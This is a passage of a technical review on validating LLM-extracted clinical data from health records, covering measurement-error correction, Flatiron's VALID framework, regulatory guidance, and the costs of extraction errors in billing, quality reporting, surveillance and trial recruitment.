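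The full matrix matters because errors in one variable can distort the coefficient of another. Suppose a study includes disease severity, which software extracted with errors, and whether each patient took a drug, which is known exactly. In the checked sample, true severity rises by 0.8 for each unit of extracted severity, and it is 0.1 higher in patients on the drug than in other patients with the same extracted severity. The naive coefficients are 0.40 for severity and 0.05 for the drug. The corrected severity coefficient is 0.40 / 0.8, or 0.50, as before. The corrected drug coefficient is 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.50, or zero. The drug looked slightly harmful only because the software underestimated how ill the patients taking it were.

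#### Equal F1, different bias

For a single yes-or-no variable, B is the share of extracted "yes" answers that are correct minus the share of extracted "no" answers that are wrong. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients have diabetes, and two systems extract diabetes status with the same F1.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 180 | 270 |
| False positives | 20 | 180 |
| False negatives | 120 | 30 |
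| Precision | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Naive coefficient if the true one is 0.50 | about 0.38 | about 0.27 |

System B shrinks the effect of diabetes much more than system A does. Sondhi notes that two systems with identical precision and recall can still produce different bias. For example, one might miss diabetes at random, while the other misses it mostly in patients on a certain drug. Only the second would have the off-diagonal slopes that distort the drug's coefficient. Precision, recall and F1 for each variable are therefore not enough for this correction, even when a company reports them under the VALID framework, a set of quality checks for extracted cancer data.

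#### Where the correction can fail

Sondhi assumes that the Cox model is correct for the true data and that event dates and outcomes contain no errors. The second assumption is reasonable for deaths from a registry, but it rules out many cancer studies, in which software also extracts the date of progression from notes. Sondhi also assumes that extraction errors are unrelated to the outcome among patients with the same true characteristics, and that the relationship between extracted and true values is linear.

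Yes-or-no variables may not meet that last assumption. The chance that a patient has diabetes must stay between 0 and 1, but a straight line through several extracted variables can go beyond either limit. In simulations with only mild departures from a straight line, the corrected 95% intervals for the two yes-or-no variables included the true value about 88% of the time. With severe departures, the intervals for one of the continuous variables included it only 81% of the time. The correction is approximate even when all the assumptions hold, but the remaining error shrinks as extraction becomes more accurate.

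Correcting for extraction errors is still much better than ignoring them. In another simulation, with 1,500 patients and a checked sample of 300, the extracted value of one yes-or-no variable was right 76% of the time. Ignoring the errors shrank the estimated coefficient to roughly half its true value of 0.50, and the interval included the true value in only 4% of trials. The correction removed nearly all of the bias, and its interval included the true value in 94% of trials. The interval also has to allow for uncertainty in B. When Sondhi treated B as exact, the intervals for the four variables included the true values in 82% to 92% of trials.

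Sondhi also tested the correction on 5,000 intensive care patients from MIMIC-IV, after adding artificial errors to three variables. Flipping about 15% of the answers on chronic lung disease gave a slope of 0.55, so data that are 85% accurate could shrink an estimated effect by nearly half. The correction brought all the coefficients closer to those from the original data. However, the added errors didn't depend on whether a patient died, while errors in real notes might.

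Doctors may document other illnesses more thoroughly in patients who are dying, which would make the software better at finding those illnesses in patients who die than in those who survive. A single matrix B can't correct for that difference. Using only notes from before follow-up begins would reduce the risk, since nobody writing them knows the outcome yet. Researchers with access to the notes are safer checking a random sample of them and using it in prediction-powered inference or design-based supervised learning, which remain valid when errors depend on the outcome.

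## What must be shown before extracted data count as research evidence?

Researchers can reach a wrong conclusion even when every field in a dataset is accurate. A study combines several fields, often for a narrow group of patients, so someone also has to show that the records make sense as a whole and that analyses with known answers produce the expected results. Regulators ask for some of these checks, almost entirely as recommendations rather than requirements. Much of the published evidence comes from Flatiron Health, which sells the kind of data it tests.

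### From accurate fields to a usable dataset

Suppose a study of a lung cancer drug depends on five extracted fields: the diagnosis, the date the cancer became advanced, a gene test result, the drug and its start date. If each field is right for 95% of patients and the errors are unrelated, all five are right for only 77%.

Some of those errors do no harm. *Considerations for the Use of Machine Learning Extracted Real-World Data* (Estevez, Benedum and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a study limited to patients who have a change in the ALK gene and took a certain drug. If software wrongly records that a patient took the drug but correctly records no ALK change, the patient is still excluded. The drug field is then more precise within the study than in the general test.

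A field can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. Flatiron's field for cancer progression (growth or spread) originally relied on clinicians' statements that the disease had worsened. In prostate cancer, a rise in the blood marker PSA may be the only sign of progression. *Customization of a Large Language Model Approach* (Magee, Ward and colleagues, 2026) found that 20% to 36% of patients, depending on the stage of treatment, had at least one progression that showed up only in PSA values.

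Many of these patients also had a progression documented by a clinician. But among patients on their second treatment for cancer that no longer responded to hormone-lowering therapy, the published ranges imply that adding PSA raised the share with any progression by at least 9 percentage points, to 77%. Software that perfectly copied every clinician's statement would have missed these additional patients. Whether a study should count them depends on its question, because a change of treatment or death followed PSA-only events less often (23% to 33%) than documented ones (41% to 57%).

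### An early test on lung cancer

One way to test a whole dataset is to run the same analysis twice, once on data abstracted by people and once on data extracted by a model. Benedum, Sondhi and colleagues (2023) did this for two analyses of Flatiron's lung cancer records in *Replication of Real-World Evidence in Oncology Using Electronic Health Record Data*. One analysis compared patients with and without a rare change in the ROS1 gene, and the other compared chemotherapy with and without the drug bevacizumab. LLMs were not yet common in this work, and the study used older machine-learning models trained on tens of thousands of human-abstracted answers per field.

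| Result | Abstracted data | Machine-extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| ROS1-positive patients | 349 | 367 |
| Their median survival | 19.6 months | 18.2 months |
| Hazard ratio for death, ROS1-positive against negative | 0.60 (0.52 to 0.69) | 0.63 (0.55 to 0.73) |
| The same, adjusted for other differences | 0.91 (0.74 to 1.12) | 0.97 (0.76 to 1.24) |
| Hazard ratio for death, with bevacizumab against without | 0.90 (0.75 to 1.08) | 0.88 (0.74 to 1.06) |

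Benedum and colleagues concluded that the results differed by less than 8% and led to the same conclusions. But a difference that small can still be a large share of the estimated effect. An adjusted hazard ratio of 0.91 means a death rate 9% lower, and 0.97 means a rate 3% lower, so two-thirds of the estimated effect disappeared. Both intervals are wide and include 1, so the two versions agree only in showing no clear effect, which is a fairly easy test to pass.

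The extracted ROS1 group also had slightly shorter survival, and fewer of its members had taken a drug that targets ROS1 (59.9% compared with 64.2%). False positives would produce both differences, but so could chance. Both versions took dates of death from a separate mortality source, so the comparison tested how well the software selected patients and dated their disease, but not how well it found deaths.

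The models had also trained on data from the same database. Benedum and colleagues acknowledge this and say that an independent test of the same size would have required abstracting the records of another 186,000 patients.

### The VALID framework

Flatiron's current method is VALID, short for Validation of Accuracy for LLM/ML-Extracted Information and Data. Estevez, Singh and colleagues proposed it in *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data* (preprint, June 2025), which a cancer informatics journal published in March 2026. Flatiron Health's summary of the journal version (2026) describes the method's three parts.

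The first requirement is to show how accurately the model extracts each field. Flatiron scores both the model and one abstractor against a second abstractor's answers for the same records. Researchers can also calculate these scores separately for each demographic group.

The second part is a set of automated checks for contradictions and implausible values. In the third, researchers repeat analyses whose results they already know from abstracted data or an outside source, such as a national registry.

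Each part can catch errors that the others miss, as these invented examples show.

| Part of VALID | Error it catches | Why the other parts could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Field-level accuracy | The software misses 15% of metastatic diagnoses at random | The remaining records are consistent, and survival among those patients is right |
| Automated checks | A diagnosis date is 20 days late, so treatment seems to start before diagnosis | The date falls within a 30-day tolerance, and 20 days hardly changes median survival |
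| Repeated analyses | The software misses 40% of the people who took one uncommon drug, mostly those who died soon after starting it | Overall recall hardly changes, and every record looks plausible |

In the last example, suppose 2% of treated patients took the uncommon drug. If recall is 60% for them and 95% for everyone else, overall recall is still 94.3%. Survival on that drug would look too long, and a comparison with abstracted data would probably reveal the problem, but only if someone repeated an analysis of that particular drug. The parts also overlap. For example, a comparison with a cancer registry could also expose the missing metastatic diagnoses, because the share of patients with metastases would be too low.

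### Progression in 14 types of cancer

Progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer progresses or the patient dies, is a common measure of whether a cancer drug works. In *Using large language models for scalable extraction of real-world progression events* (2025), Flatiron researchers had an LLM find progressions and their dates in records covering 14 types of cancer. Flatiron Health (2025) reported that the model, from Anthropic's Claude family, had F1 scores similar to a human abstractor's and gave nearly identical estimates of progression-free survival. The announcement gives no figures for individual cancers, so it is hard to judge how close the estimates were.

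Lead researcher Aaron Cohen told Borfitz (2025, *More Personalized Medicine Possible Using Large Language Models*) that results were weaker for endometrial cancer, melanoma and liver cancer. The model had trouble distinguishing the tests that first established advanced disease from an early progression. This could seriously distort a study, because a false progression near the start of treatment makes the treatment appear to fail almost immediately.

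Cohen also said the model tends to struggle with the same cases as people do. Flatiron based its prompts on the guidance it gives abstractors, so some of the close agreement may come from shared mistakes.

Flatiron presented a separate check for bias at the same conference, on breast cancer and metastatic diagnoses. Recall was higher for Black patients than for White patients, and precision was higher for Latinx patients than for White patients. Recall was lower for patients aged 75 and over than for younger ones. Cohen suggested that some older patients spend the winter elsewhere and see another doctor, which leaves gaps in their records. But an abstractor reading the same records would face the same gaps, so they don't obviously explain why the model found less.

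### Prostate cancer in the United States and Britain

Ward, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model (LLM)-Derived Prostate Cancer Real-World Dataset*, applied VALID to data on 373,524 US patients with prostate cancer. The model's F1 was 2.1% below the abstractors' for the first diagnosis and its date, 2.1% below for metastatic diagnosis and its date, and 0.5% below for whether the cancer still responded to hormone-lowering treatment. Lhoste, Sujenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Validation of Accuracy for Large Language Model*, studied 13,901 British patients with prostate cancer. They report gaps of up to 2.6 percentage points for the date of first diagnosis and 2.3 for the date of metastatic diagnosis, accepting dates within 30 days.

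Both reports give the gap but not the F1 scores. A gap of two points could mean 95% against 97%, or 78% against 80%, and a researcher would want to know which. The test sets were also fairly small, with 349 to 500 patients in the US and 587 in Britain. If the model and the abstractor were each right for about 90% of 500 patients, the margin of error on the gap could be nearly 4 points.

The automated checks gave mixed results. In Britain, 0.3% of patients whose cancer had already spread at diagnosis had had their prostate removed, compared with 15.2% of those whose cancer spread later. This fits medical practice, since surgeons rarely remove the prostate once the cancer has spread. In the US data, the share of patients who had more than one line of therapy while their metastatic cancer still responded to hormone-lowering treatment was 3.3% higher than in the abstracted data. The software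 may have split some lines of therapy in two or recorded resistance too late.

The table shows the repeated analyses. The British survival times run from the metastatic diagnosis.

| Result | LLM-extracted data | Comparison data | Source of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, median survival, hormone-blocking drugs | 25.3 months (24.9 to 25.8) | 24.4 months (23.7 to 25.1) | Abstractors |
| US, median survival, PARP inhibitors | 15.8 months (13.9 to 17.2) | 15.9 months (14.5 to 17.8) | Abstractors |
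| Britain, median survival, hormone-blocking drugs | 44.8 months (41.5 to 47.8) | 42.3 months (38.7 to 47.8) | Abstractors |
| Britain, median survival, taxane chemotherapy | 37.1 months (33.3 to 42.0) | 37.0 months (33.1 to 44.6) | Abstractors |
| Britain, one-year survival, stage IV | 85.4% | 84.3% | National registry |
| Britain, metastatic at diagnosis, 2021 | 18.6% | 16.4% | National registry |

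These matches are close enough to describe how long patients typically live. The 0.9-month gap in the first row may not be due to chance, because the two intervals barely overlap. A gap that size would matter when comparing two drugs whose true effects differ by only a month or two.

The registry figures are the most independent evidence, since another organisation collected them, but they are also the hardest to interpret. Metastatic disease may be more common among patients at Flatiron's hospitals than among patients nationally. Estevez and colleagues noted in 2022 that a result can differ from a published one because the patients differ, even if the extraction is accurate.

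### What a matching survival curve leaves open

Extracted data that reproduce one survival curve can still give wrong results in another analysis. Suppose equal numbers of patients take two drugs, and 70% survive a year on the first and 50% on the second. The software wrongly records a random fifth of each group as taking the other drug. One-year survival for all treated patients is 60% in both the true and the extracted data. But survival by recorded drug is 66% and 54%, so the difference between the drugs shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12.

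Estevez and colleagues had already addressed this objection in their 2022 framework. They accept that nobody can test every possible use, but recommend repeating a representative set of analyses. If abstracted data exist for the same patients, researchers can also test how different kinds of error would change the result. In *Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?*, Estevez (2025) adds that the repeated analyses should cover the uses and patient groups that matter to the researcher.

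This reply is reasonable when the new study closely resembles one that somebody has repeated. But a study of a new drug may have no known result to compare with. Having people check a random sample of that study's own patients in each treatment group is stronger evidence, and it allows the corrections described in the previous section.

There is no agreed score at which extracted data become good enough. Estevez and colleagues mention a proposal that data meant for regulators should have recall above 85% and precision above 90%, but it was a starting point for discussion and had no empirical study behind it. A universal threshold seems unlikely to work, since two systems with the same F1 can bias a result by different amounts. *Real-World Data Quality Framework for Oncology Time to Treatment Discontinuation Use Case* (Ru, Sillah and colleagues, 2024), from the drug company Merck, assesses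 data quality for only one outcome, how long patients stay on a cancer drug.

#### Who has checked the results?

Flatiron is an affiliate of the drug company Roche and has a commercial interest in passing its own tests. Flatiron Health (2026) says that every dataset it produces with LLMs goes through VALID, and that the framework gives customers confidence in decisions based on the data. Flatiron employees carried out all the applications of VALID described here. No outside group appears to have repeated them on the same records, which would require access to the patients' notes. The methods are still sensible, and Flatiron deserves credit for publishing its weaker results too. But tests by an outside team that chose its own analyses would be much better evidence.

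Related work doesn't fill this gap. *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models* describes an LLM that produced nearly correct survival curves from synthetic letters about 80 leukaemia patients. When the researchers added errors to 40 synthetic letters, typing mistakes didn't reduce accuracy, but contradictions and missing facts, both common in real charts, reduced it substantially.

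Ontada, another oncology data company, has applied different quality frameworks to its own database. In *Enhancing Real-World Data (RWD) Quality*, its researchers also compared their data with the US National Death Index. The comparison is a useful outside check on deaths, but it can't show whether the software extracted a progression date correctly.

### What regulators require and what they recommend

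Most of the documents that bear directly on extracted data are advice.

| Document | Latest status | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on health records and insurance claims, July 2024 | Final, not binding | Reliable and relevant data, with methods and validation set out in advance |
| FDA guidance on AI in regulatory decisions, January 2025 | Draft | Evidence of credibility in proportion to the risk of the particular use |
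| Ten AI principles from the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), January 2026 | Principles to consider | Management of risk over the product's whole life |
| EMA framework on the quality of real-world data | Guidance | Assessment of data quality for regulatory decisions |
| Real-world evidence framework of NICE, which assesses treatments for the NHS in England | Guidance | Clear reporting of how data were collected, processed and analysed |

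*Real-World Data* (2024), from the US Food and Drug Administration, is the most relevant guidance. It covers studies that use health records or medical claims to support a decision on a drug's safety or effectiveness. "Reliability" includes accuracy, completeness and traceability, which means that a reviewer can follow a value back to its origin. "Relevance" includes having the key variables and enough representative patients. Under the guidance, companies should submit the protocol and statistical plan before the study, along with the results of any validation studies.

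The guidance also covers AI that extracts data from free text. A summary titled *Real-World Data* explains that the protocol should give the algorithm's assumptions and parameters, the data used to build it, whether experts supervised it, and the validation measures. According to Citeline's *Real-World Data*, the final version, unlike the 2021 draft, bases the amount of validation on how certain the answer needs to be and how much misclassification could change it. A field that defines the main outcome therefore needs more checking than one that only describes patients' smoking history.

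"Should" means "recommended" in these documents, and a company may take another approach if it satisfies the underlying laws and regulations, which are binding. But the agency that gives the advice also decides on the drug, so ignoring the advice is risky.

The guidance on AI is less settled. *AI in drug development* (Craven, 2025) describes its central idea as assessing an AI system's credibility for one defined use. The same extraction model could then be acceptable for finding trial candidates but not for measuring a drug's effect. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, which lists publications up to January 2026, still labels the guidance a draft. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported in July that turnover among senior officials had made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain, so progress may be slow.

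*EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes the agencies' ten principles as considerations for companies. The principles cover AI throughout drug development, with little specific to clinical notes. For health technology assessment, Benedum and colleagues argue that bodies deciding what to pay for can evaluate machine-extracted evidence much as they evaluate manually abstracted evidence. That seems fair only if the study also reports the extraction error rate in each group it compares.

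#### Reporting guidelines and a plan made in advance

Reporting guidelines list what researchers should disclose, but the older ones fit LLMs poorly. *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI*, a review mainly of tools that advise doctors, explains that TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI assume defined inputs and outputs, whereas an LLM's answers also depend on the prompt and settings. TRIPOD-LLM, a checklist published in 2025, covers biomedical studies that use LLMs. Following a checklist makes a study easier to judge, but a fully reported extraction can still be inaccurate.

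*CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), a protocol for a study of prostate scans, specifies its checks in advance. Two clinically trained annotators will independently review the charts of at least 200 randomly sampled patients. The researchers will calculate precision, recall and F1 for every extracted variable, and any variable below a set F1 threshold will go to a second review. They will link each value to its source document and publish the prompts, the model version and the validation results.

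Recall for a condition that only 10% of the 200 patients have would be estimated from 20 cases, so it could be imprecise. The researchers will also treat all LLM-derived variables as missing for any patient whose extraction repeatedly fails. If extraction fails most often on long, complicated charts, the patients with missing data will tend to be the sickest, which could bias the results.

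## What are the risks when extracted data guide care, reporting or payment?

The harm from an extraction error depends on who acts on it and whether anyone would notice it. In patient care, missing a condition usually does more harm than wrongly reporting one, because people check the patients that software flags and seldom look at the rest. In billing, wrongly reporting a condition can be worse, because the hospital may charge for an illness the patient doesn't have.

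None of the studies described below traced a patient's injury to an extraction error, but most weren't designed to detect such injuries. The studies document wrong codes, wrong judgments about sepsis care and missed symptoms, and these errors could plausibly lead to injuries. Injuries could also happen without language models, since human reviewers make mistakes too and many notes go unread.

| Use | What software extracts | Who acts on it | Which error does more harm | Who could notice |
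|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality reporting | Whether care met each requirement | Hospital managers, Medicare | A false "pass" for patients, a false "fail" for the hospital | Quality staff, mostly for a "fail" |
| Billing | Diagnosis codes | Insurers | An extra code for the insurer, a missed one for the hospital | Coders and auditors |
| Social needs | Problems such as unstable housing | Social workers | A miss | The patient, if somebody asks |
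| Infection surveillance | Symptoms | Public health officials | A rise in misses during an outbreak | Laboratories, later |
| Trial recruitment | Whether a patient meets the entry criteria | Research staff | A miss | Almost nobody |

### What each kind of error costs

Because F1 gives both kinds of error equal weight, it can favour the wrong system. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a condition.

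| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 45 | 35 |
| Misses | 5 | 15 |
| False alarms | 38 | 5 |
| F1 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 20 and a false alarm 1 | 138 | 305 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 1 and a false alarm 5 | 195 | 40 |

System B has the higher F1, but system A is cheaper whenever a miss costs more than 3.3 times as much as a false alarm. If the software gives a well-calibrated probability for each patient, a hospital can build the costs into its threshold:

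flag the patient if probability > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

With these costs, the threshold is about 5% for recruitment and about 83% for billing. A hospital could therefore use one model for both, but it should set a different threshold for each.

### Hospital quality reporting

SEP-1 is a US measure of how hospitals treat severe sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It covers steps such as taking blood cultures and giving antibiotics and fluids on time. An abstractor follows a 63-step process to review each case, and the case fails if it misses any requirement.

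Boussina, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models for More Efficient Reporting of Hospital Quality Measures*, tested an LLM system on 100 cases that the University of California San Diego's hospitals had already reported. Ordinary code followed the measure's 63 steps and read the structured data. When a step depended on the notes, a small open model answered from six retrieved passages. The system agreed with the manual result (pass, fail or outside the measure) in 90 cases (kappa 0.82), and a physician reviewed the other ten.

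| Source of disagreement | Cases | Which was more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| When the notes documented the infection | 3 | System in 2, abstractor in 1 |
| A sign of organ failure that the abstractor missed | 2 | System |
| Data missing from the system's input, such as some blood pressures | 3 | Abstractor |
| Palliative care interpreted too broadly | 1 | Abstractor |
| A delay in blood cultures excused too readily | 1 | Abstractor |

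If the 90 matching results were all correct, the system was right in 94 cases and the abstractors in 96. The physician also checked a random tenth of the matching cases and found no errors. Three of the system's six mistakes came from missing data fields, which the researchers later added.

A few errors can noticeably change a hospital's published result, because most of the 100 cases were not eligible for the measure. The system judged that 19 of 39 eligible patients met the measure (48.7%), while the hospitals had reported 16 of 38 (42.1%).

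Manual review of SEP-1 is also unreliable. Boussina and colleagues cite a study in which three reviewers had a kappa of 0.39 on whether cases passed, and in 36% of cases agreed on when sepsis began. The system's kappa of 0.82 isn't directly comparable, because it includes many patients outside the measure. Boussina and colleagues also cite an estimate that all quality reporting at one US hospital took more than 100,000 hours and cost over $5 million.

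*Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial of whether faster measurement changes care. The trial randomised 66 emergency physicians. The intervention group received feedback on every eligible case soon after the patient's discharge. The others received feedback, usually three to four months later, only on cases that were among the 20 a month the hospitals sent to Medicare.

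Among 301 patients in the trial, compliance was 82.9% with rapid feedback and 70.1% without it. The LLM agreed with expert reviewers in 92% of cases and disagreed on about 24 patients. Experts reviewed every included case and made the final decision, so the trial didn't test what would happen if doctors received the LLM's verdicts unchecked.

Part of the improvement may also come from changes in documentation rather than treatment. The largest difference was in the fluid requirement, which was unmet for 1.7% of patients in the intervention group and 13.2% in the control group. A doctor can meet that requirement while giving less fluid by documenting a reason, such as heart failure. Deaths and intensive care admissions did not differ significantly between the groups, but the trial was too small to detect a modest effect on deaths.

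SEP-1 results now affect hospital payments, so hospitals have a reason to contest a false "fail" but little reason to investigate a false "pass". If staff recheck only the failures, the remaining errors will make care look better than it was. Rechecking a random sample of passes would reveal this bias.

### Billing and diagnosis codes

US hospitals choose from more than 70,000 diagnosis codes in ICD-10-CM. In many countries, diagnosis codes help place each admission in a payment group with a fixed price. A missed code can therefore reduce the hospital's income, and an extra one can lead to an overpayment and an audit.

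#### What the "below 50%" result measured

Mount Sinai's *Despite AI Advancements, Human Oversight Remains Essential* (2024) reports that GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama-2-70b all produced the right billing code less than half the time. GPT-4 did best, exactly matching 33.9% of ICD-10-CM codes, 45.9% of codes from the older ICD-9-CM and 49.8% of procedure codes.

Researchers gave the models the official description of each of more than 27,000 codes, not patient notes, and asked for the matching code, so this was mainly a test of memory. Matheson and colleagues' cardiac registry paper misleadingly describes the result as accuracy against codes assigned by clinicians.

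The test also gave a code used once a year as much weight as one used thousands of times. *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues, 2024) also examined 200 ICD-10-CM codes sampled by how often the hospitals used them. GPT-4 gave the right code or an equivalent for 78% of these.

A model that has memorised the codes can still miscode clinical notes. In *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models* (2025), fine-tuning on code descriptions raised the models' exact matches from under 1% to 97%. On real clinical notes, exact matches reached only 69%, even after further training.

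#### Looking codes up

Language models can assign diagnosis codes more accurately when they look them up instead of relying on memory. Mount Sinai's *Adding a Lookup Step Makes AI Better at Assigning Medical Diagnosis Codes* describes a 2025 test of nine models on 500 emergency visits. Each model first described the diagnosis in words. Software then retrieved ten similar descriptions from past hospital records, and the model chose among them. Every model improved, and blinded reviewers often rated the results above the physicians' own codes. The test covered only the main diagnosis of patients who went home, which is much easier than finding every billable condition in a hospital stay.

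In *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested the harder task on 150 discharge summaries. They compared Claude Opus 4.6 with PLM-ICD, a BERT-type classifier trained on summaries from the same hospital. The table gives micro F1, grouped by how often a code appeared in the classifier's training data.

| System | Rare codes | Uncommon codes | Common codes |
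|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD, trained classifier | 0.227 | 0.471 | 0.656 |
| Opus 4.6, no lookup | 0.182 | 0.285 | 0.498 |
| Opus 4.6, free use of lookup tools | 0.354 | 0.425 | 0.577 |
| Opus 4.6, fixed sequence of steps | 0.560 | 0.483 | 0.607 |

Lookup nearly doubled Opus 4.6's score on rare codes, but the trained classifier still did best on common ones. On a separate set of injury codes, the fixed sequence failed almost completely, with an F1 of no more than 0.027, while Opus 4.6 scored between 0.276 and 0.363 when it could use the tools freely. An injury may need one code for the wound, another for its cause and a third for where it happened. Most of the injury codes that models missed had never come up in their searches.

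When Opus 4.6 could search freely, 56% of the codes it submitted matched the reference. Some mismatches may be errors in the reference, which includes codes for conditions that the notes don't mention. Opus 4.6 is no longer Anthropic's newest model, so current models may do better. A hospital still could not safely bill from output like this without review.

#### How much money is at stake?

A wrong code doesn't necessarily change the bill. *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration* (Chen, Hsu and Chen, 2026) tested the effect of removing, one at a time, 20 codes associated with expensive admissions or large total payments. For 14 of them, removal never changed the US payment group. Removing the code for acute kidney failure changed it in 3.6% of 2,988 admissions, and removing the code for anaemia from blood loss changed it in 8.6% of 1,565.

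However, real errors occur several at a time. By the study's counts, the best classifier missed about seven codes per admission and added about five wrong ones. Several errors together could change a payment group when one alone would not.

The same study estimates that this classifier's errors put 8.4 billion New Taiwan dollars at risk across 19,827 admissions. That is about 424,000 per admission, nearly eight times the standard payment for an admission with a cost weight of 1. The figure is too large to be a forecast of lost income because the calculation weights each error by the typical price of admissions with that code, whether or not the error changes the payment. Chen, Hsu and Chen describe the score as an association. The score also counts an extra code as half as serious as a missed one, so it suits a hospital concerned about lost income better than an insurer concerned about overpaying.

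#### Coding with human review

Dai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM*, tested coding assistance in live use at a Taiwanese hospital. Over 13 weeks, ten professional coders coded 10,688 summaries, either alone or with suggestions from one of three models. All three models saved time, and the researchers report that accuracy did not drop.

PubMedGPT-2 saved coders the most time but found only 42% of the codes in the trial's records, compared with 73% for BioMistral. Coders may have finished sooner because they had fewer suggestions to check, so time saved is a poor measure of quality. The best version of BioMistral had an F1 of 0.78 on the trial's records but 0.64 on records from a second hospital.

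Dai and colleagues also warn about over-coding from the medical history. Coders should include a past illness only if it affected the current stay, so a model can correctly identify a past illness and still add a code that doesn't belong on the bill.

Manual coding is slow and inconsistent too. Coders in Taiwan average 22 minutes per inpatient record, and Chen, Hsu and Chen cite error rates of 3% to 30%, depending on the complexity of the case.

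### Social needs

Clinicians often mention a patient's housing, money or transport problems in a note without recording them anywhere else. *Deploying an AI-Based Social Needs Extraction Engine* (Raths, 2026) describes a system at Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital that searches both notes and structured data for 22 kinds of social and behavioural need. The system also matches patients with services and can help fill in about 20 referral forms. Social workers review the assessments and matches before any recommendation reaches a patient.

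That review should catch many false alarms, such as a housing problem that the patient has since solved. A false alarm that gets through could waste an appointment or leave a damaging label in the patient's record, such as drug use that the note attributed to a relative. These harms are plausible, but the article doesn't document any.

A miss is harder to catch, because a social worker may never see a patient whose need the system overlooked. The hospital is developing follow-up to find out whether referrals lead to help, but this will cover only referred patients. To measure misses, staff would have to interview a random sample of patients the system didn't flag. Interviews would also reveal needs that nobody wrote down, which no extraction system can find.

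A fair evaluation compares the system with what the hospital would do without it. If social workers would never have read most of these notes, even a system that misses a third of the recorded needs could help many more people. But some patients could be worse off if staff stop asking patients about their needs because they expect the software to find them.

### Infection surveillance

Public health officials watch for sudden increases in symptoms, so they can tolerate errors that stay constant better than errors that change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance of Large Language Models in Extracting Intestinal Symptoms*, tested 12 small open models on 1,000 chief complaints (short statements of why the patient came) from Wuhan, China. The task was to identify diarrhoea, vomiting, abdominal pain, fever, nausea and rash.

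The best model, Qwen3-8B, had a macro F1 of 0.89, a recall of 0.91 and a precision of 0.88. Most models identified diarrhoea well. Nausea was the hardest symptom to identify, and only two models reached an F1 of 0.5 for it.

Recall would probably be lower in practice. The researchers used keywords to select complaints that might concern intestinal symptoms, so complaints that described the illness in unusual words may never have reached the models. They also recorded "no symptoms" whenever software couldn't read a model's output. In live use, formatting errors could therefore look like a fall in illness. Counting unreadable answers separately would prevent this.

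Suppose a city has 1,000 true cases of diarrhoea a week, and a system with Qwen3-8B's average precision and recall reports about 1,034. An outbreak then adds 200 cases. If the error rates stay the same, the reported count rises to about 1,216 and officials can see the outbreak. But if a new note template cuts recall to 0.76 the same week, the system reports about 1,036, almost the same as before the outbreak.

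Slow extraction can also delay warnings. The city's platform collected about 168 million outpatient records in three years, or roughly 153,000 a day. Qwen3-8B takes 3.64 seconds per record, so it would need more than six days on one graphics processor to process one day's records. Gemma3-12B would need about 14 hours but had a lower F1 of 0.77. Keyword filtering and batch processing would reduce both times, but a faster model with more false alarms could still give an earlier warning than a more accurate one.

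A false alarm makes officials investigate needlessly, and repeated false alarms could lead them to ignore the system. They can limit this harm by waiting for laboratory results before taking drastic action. Relying on laboratory results alone, without reading the complaints, would produce fewer false alarms but a later warning.

*Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models* (Pak, Kanjilal and colleagues, 2025) extracted symptoms from the admission notes of 104,248 patients with possible infection, with accuracy comparable to physicians' chart review. The symptoms fell into seven groups that correlated with the source of infection, the risk of drug-resistant bacteria and death. One missed symptom hardly affects a citywide count, but it could matter if a doctor relied on these groups to choose a patient's antibiotic.

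### Trial recruitment

Software can search notes for patients who might qualify for a clinical trial, and research staff then check the candidates. Staff can rule out a wrongly flagged patient with a few minutes of reading, but an eligible patient the software misses may never hear of the trial.

Trials usually have both entry requirements and exclusions, so either kind of extraction error can hide an eligible patient. Suppose a trial has four requirements and eight exclusions. For eligible patients, the software finds each required fact 95% of the time and wrongly reports each exclusion 2% of the time. If the errors are independent, the share of eligible patients it finds is:

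0.95⁴ × 0.98⁸ = 0.69

The software would miss 31 of every 100 eligible patients, even though its individual answers are nearly all correct. If the trial excluded people with a previous cancer, mistaking the mother's breast cancer for the patient's would be enough to rule the patient out.

Software can reduce these losses by rejecting a patient only on clear evidence and treating a missing fact as unknown. Staff would have more charts to check, but that is usually worth the extra work if the trial is short of participants. Accuracy on individual fields doesn't measure how many patients the whole search misses. To estimate that, staff have to read a random sample of the charts the software rejected.

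Missing a trial could matter greatly to a patient with few treatments left, although it is not an injury in itself. It also affects the research if the software more often misses patients with long or poorly organised records. Manual screening also misses patients when staff have time to read only some of the charts. A system that misses 31% of eligible patients could still find more than a coordinator who relies on referrals, and a hospital can use both.

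### How errors persist in records

An extraction error is easiest to correct before it enters the permanent record. Suppose software mistakes a mother's breast cancer for the patient's own and adds it to the patient's problem list, the summary of illnesses that clinicians see when they open the chart. A doctor copies the list into a new note, which now says "history of breast cancer". The next time software reads the chart, it can quote that note accurately, so checking the quote against the note won't reveal the error.

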